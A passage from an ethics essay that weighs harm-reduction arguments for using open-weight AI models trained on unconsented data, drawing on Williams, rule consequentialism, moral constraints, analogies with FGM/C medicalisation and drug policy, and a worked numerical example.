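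The argument from integrity also fits people better than companies, because Williams was concerned with what a person takes their life to be about. The argument has little bearing on Doctorow's checking for typos. But it may give an illustrator who has spent thirty years learning to draw a good reason to refuse an image generator, even if it is the least harmful one and her clients will get the pictures somewhere else.

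Consequentialists can reply that George would be miserable in the job. Williams answers that if taking it is best, a utilitarian has to regard George's guilt as irrational and give it little weight. Consequentialists can also reply that George would set a bad example, but Williams doubts this because hardly anyone would notice what George did. The argument about setting a bad example works much better for AI developers, because their releases are public. If a developer announces that it is publishing because others would, its rivals can use the same excuse.

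Indirect consequentialists think people often produce better results by keeping firm commitments than by calculating the consequences each time. The world might be safer if chemists simply refused to work on poison gas, without first estimating how keen their replacements would be. Peter Railton and Amartya Sen, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as indirect utilitarians, count people's ability to act on their own commitments among the things that matter. Such views could justify George's refusal. Williams would still object that George refuses because he thinks the work is wrong, not because refusing is a useful habit.

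A rule-based consequentialist asks what would happen if everyone followed the same rule. Matuschak recommends this question to people who think their own choices are too small to matter. If every chemist took the job whenever someone else would, the laboratory would never have trouble hiring. If every developer released a model whenever it expected a rival to, they might all release models that none of them would have released alone. "Others would do it" is therefore a dangerous excuse, judged by the outcomes when everyone acts on it.

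But useful rules are hard to write. Matuschak tries "Do not invent tools which displace jobs" and rejects it because it would have ruled out the steam engine. When he adds conditions about retraining, new jobs and unemployment benefits, nobody can tell whether a particular invention meets them. A rule against using any work without permission would also rule out too much, including search engines, as Doctorow says, and adding enough exceptions would bring back the case-by-case estimates the rule was meant to replace.

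### Wrongs that prevent more wrongs

Suppose a developer could build a free model by taking 1,000 novels without permission, and that the model would drive a rival out of business before it took 10,000. If the harm to each author is the same, the harm-reduction rule favours taking the 1,000. But many people believe in moral constraints, which forbid certain acts even when they would prevent more acts of the same kind. On this view, an author has a right to refuse, and the developer can't override it by pointing to nine other authors who will benefit.

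The rule-based reply helps here too. If companies could take books whenever they expected a rival to take more, each would find such a rival, and authors would lose more books overall. But this reply makes the prohibition depend on how other companies would behave. Someone who believes in the constraint thinks taking the books would be wrong even if no other company copied it.

Weinstock (2020), in *Disagreement, Unenforceability, and Harm Reduction*, looks for a limit to harm reduction that does not depend on outcomes alone. Some people who would like to ban a practice accept harm reduction because a ban would not work. Others accept it because reasonable people disagree about whether the practice is wrong, so it makes sense to set that question aside and talk about harms. Weinstock prefers the second attitude because it respects both sides and allows that some practices are ones no reasonable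 person could defend. He cites the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who was thinking of bargains with the Nazis when he argued that people must refuse some compromises even if accepting them would reduce harm.

Training on data without consent is not in that category. Judges disagree about it, and so do programmers who dislike the AI companies equally, so it is the kind of dispute where Weinstock would expect discussing harms to be useful. But nobody has to join that discussion on the terms that open-weight supporters propose. An author who says "you should have asked me" isn't being unreasonable, and reducing the total harm would not address her objection.

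If such a constraint exists, harm reduction is not a complete guide to what people should do, though they could still use it to choose among the options the constraint allows. The constraint would apply most clearly to developers, who decide whose work to take. A user who downloads the finished model takes nothing directly from authors, so opponents of downloading need a further argument, such as one based on complicity or respect.

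### When second best becomes permanent

People often defend a less harmful version of a bad practice as a step towards ending it. *Medicalized Female Genital Mutilation/Cutting* notes that some policies allow milder or safer cutting as "temporary transitional measures" for people who are not ready to stop. Leye, Van Eekert and colleagues (2019), in *Debating medicalization of Female Genital Mutilation/Cutting (FGM/C)*, worry that doctors' involvement makes the practice look legitimate. In Indonesia, midwives and other medical staff carried out 32 per cent of the cutting in 2003 and 52 per cent in 2013. Anecdotal reports suggest that midwives cut more severely than traditional practitioners. But Leye and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much medical cutting has affected efforts to end the practice.

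Open-weight models could have a similar effect. Once universities and hospitals depend on free models trained on data used without consent, they may lose interest in asking for better ones, and legislators may consider the matter settled. Drug policy offers some evidence on the other side. Kleinig says needle programmes can lead people into treatment, and recalls that critics once expected seat belts to make drivers reckless. An open-weight model might likewise be a step towards one trained on consented data, since an institution that has learned to run its own model can replace it fairly easily.

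A consequentialist can include the delay in the calculation. Suppose harm has the invented totals of 14 a year for subscriptions and 8 for open-weight models. If everyone kept their subscriptions, public anger would bring in a licensing law after 5 years, and harm would then fall to 5 a year. Over 20 years the total would be 5 × 14 + 15 × 5, or 145. If everyone moved to open-weight models and the law came after *T* years, the total would be 8*T* + 5(20 − *T*), or 100 + 3*T*. With a law after 10 years, that is 130, so switching still does less harm. The totals are equal when *T* is 15, so in this example open-weight models do more harm over the 20 years only if they delay the law by more than ten years.

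Nobody knows the real delay, and people who have to guess will be tempted to choose a convenient number. Matuschak, a software designer, felt this temptation when he wanted to build a reading tool with a language model. Friends told him that he was "just not that important", so his project could hardly speed up AI development. He agreed that his direct effect would be small, but young designers copied his work, start-ups turned it into products, and those products attracted investors who did not share his scruples. He also noticed that some ideas attracted him partly because they would win him approval.

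So he committed in advance not to publish an AI system unless he thought it likely to have significant social benefit, not to enthuse about other people's AI papers on social media, and not to work on anything likely to directly put people out of work. Commitments like these make it harder to invent an excuse later, because the person has already said what would count as one. A university could do the same by setting a date to look again for a model trained on data used with consent, and by asking an authors' group to check its estimate of the harm.

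Developers have the most to gain from a generous estimate, but users also like to think their habits are harmless. People who refuse AI can also be biased. If they have no use for it, they lose nothing by refusing and may exaggerate the good that refusing does. King's criticism of people who defend drug programmes applies to all three groups. He says that when defenders count a programme's possible harms at all, they usually count the ones that research has already shown to be small.

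### What the comparison is good for

King thinks "harm reduction" is the wrong name for drug programmes, but he accepts that trying to add up benefits and harms makes people face the trade-offs in a policy. In the AI dispute, it makes them compare things they could actually do. It also exposes gestures that help nobody:

- Someone who leaves ChatGPT for Claude in protest at pirated books has moved their money to another company that used them.
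- Someone who installs Llama to weaken OpenAI, but keeps paying for ChatGPT, has taken nothing away from OpenAI.
- A university that bans chatbots to protect authors, while its students carry on with free accounts, has protected no authors and has lost its chance to offer something better.

These examples only require asking who would be better off, without settling how much concentration matters compared with consent or whether training is theft. An act that helps nobody may still express respect for authors.

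People who rely on harm reduction have to accept its results when the evidence changes. King warns defenders of drug programmes that if they justify a programme only by its net effect, they will have to abandon it if that effect turns out to be bad, even if compassion was their real reason for starting it. Similarly, someone who chose an open-weight model only to weaken closed labs would have to find another reason to use it, or stop using it, if such models turned out to do nothing to weaken those labs.
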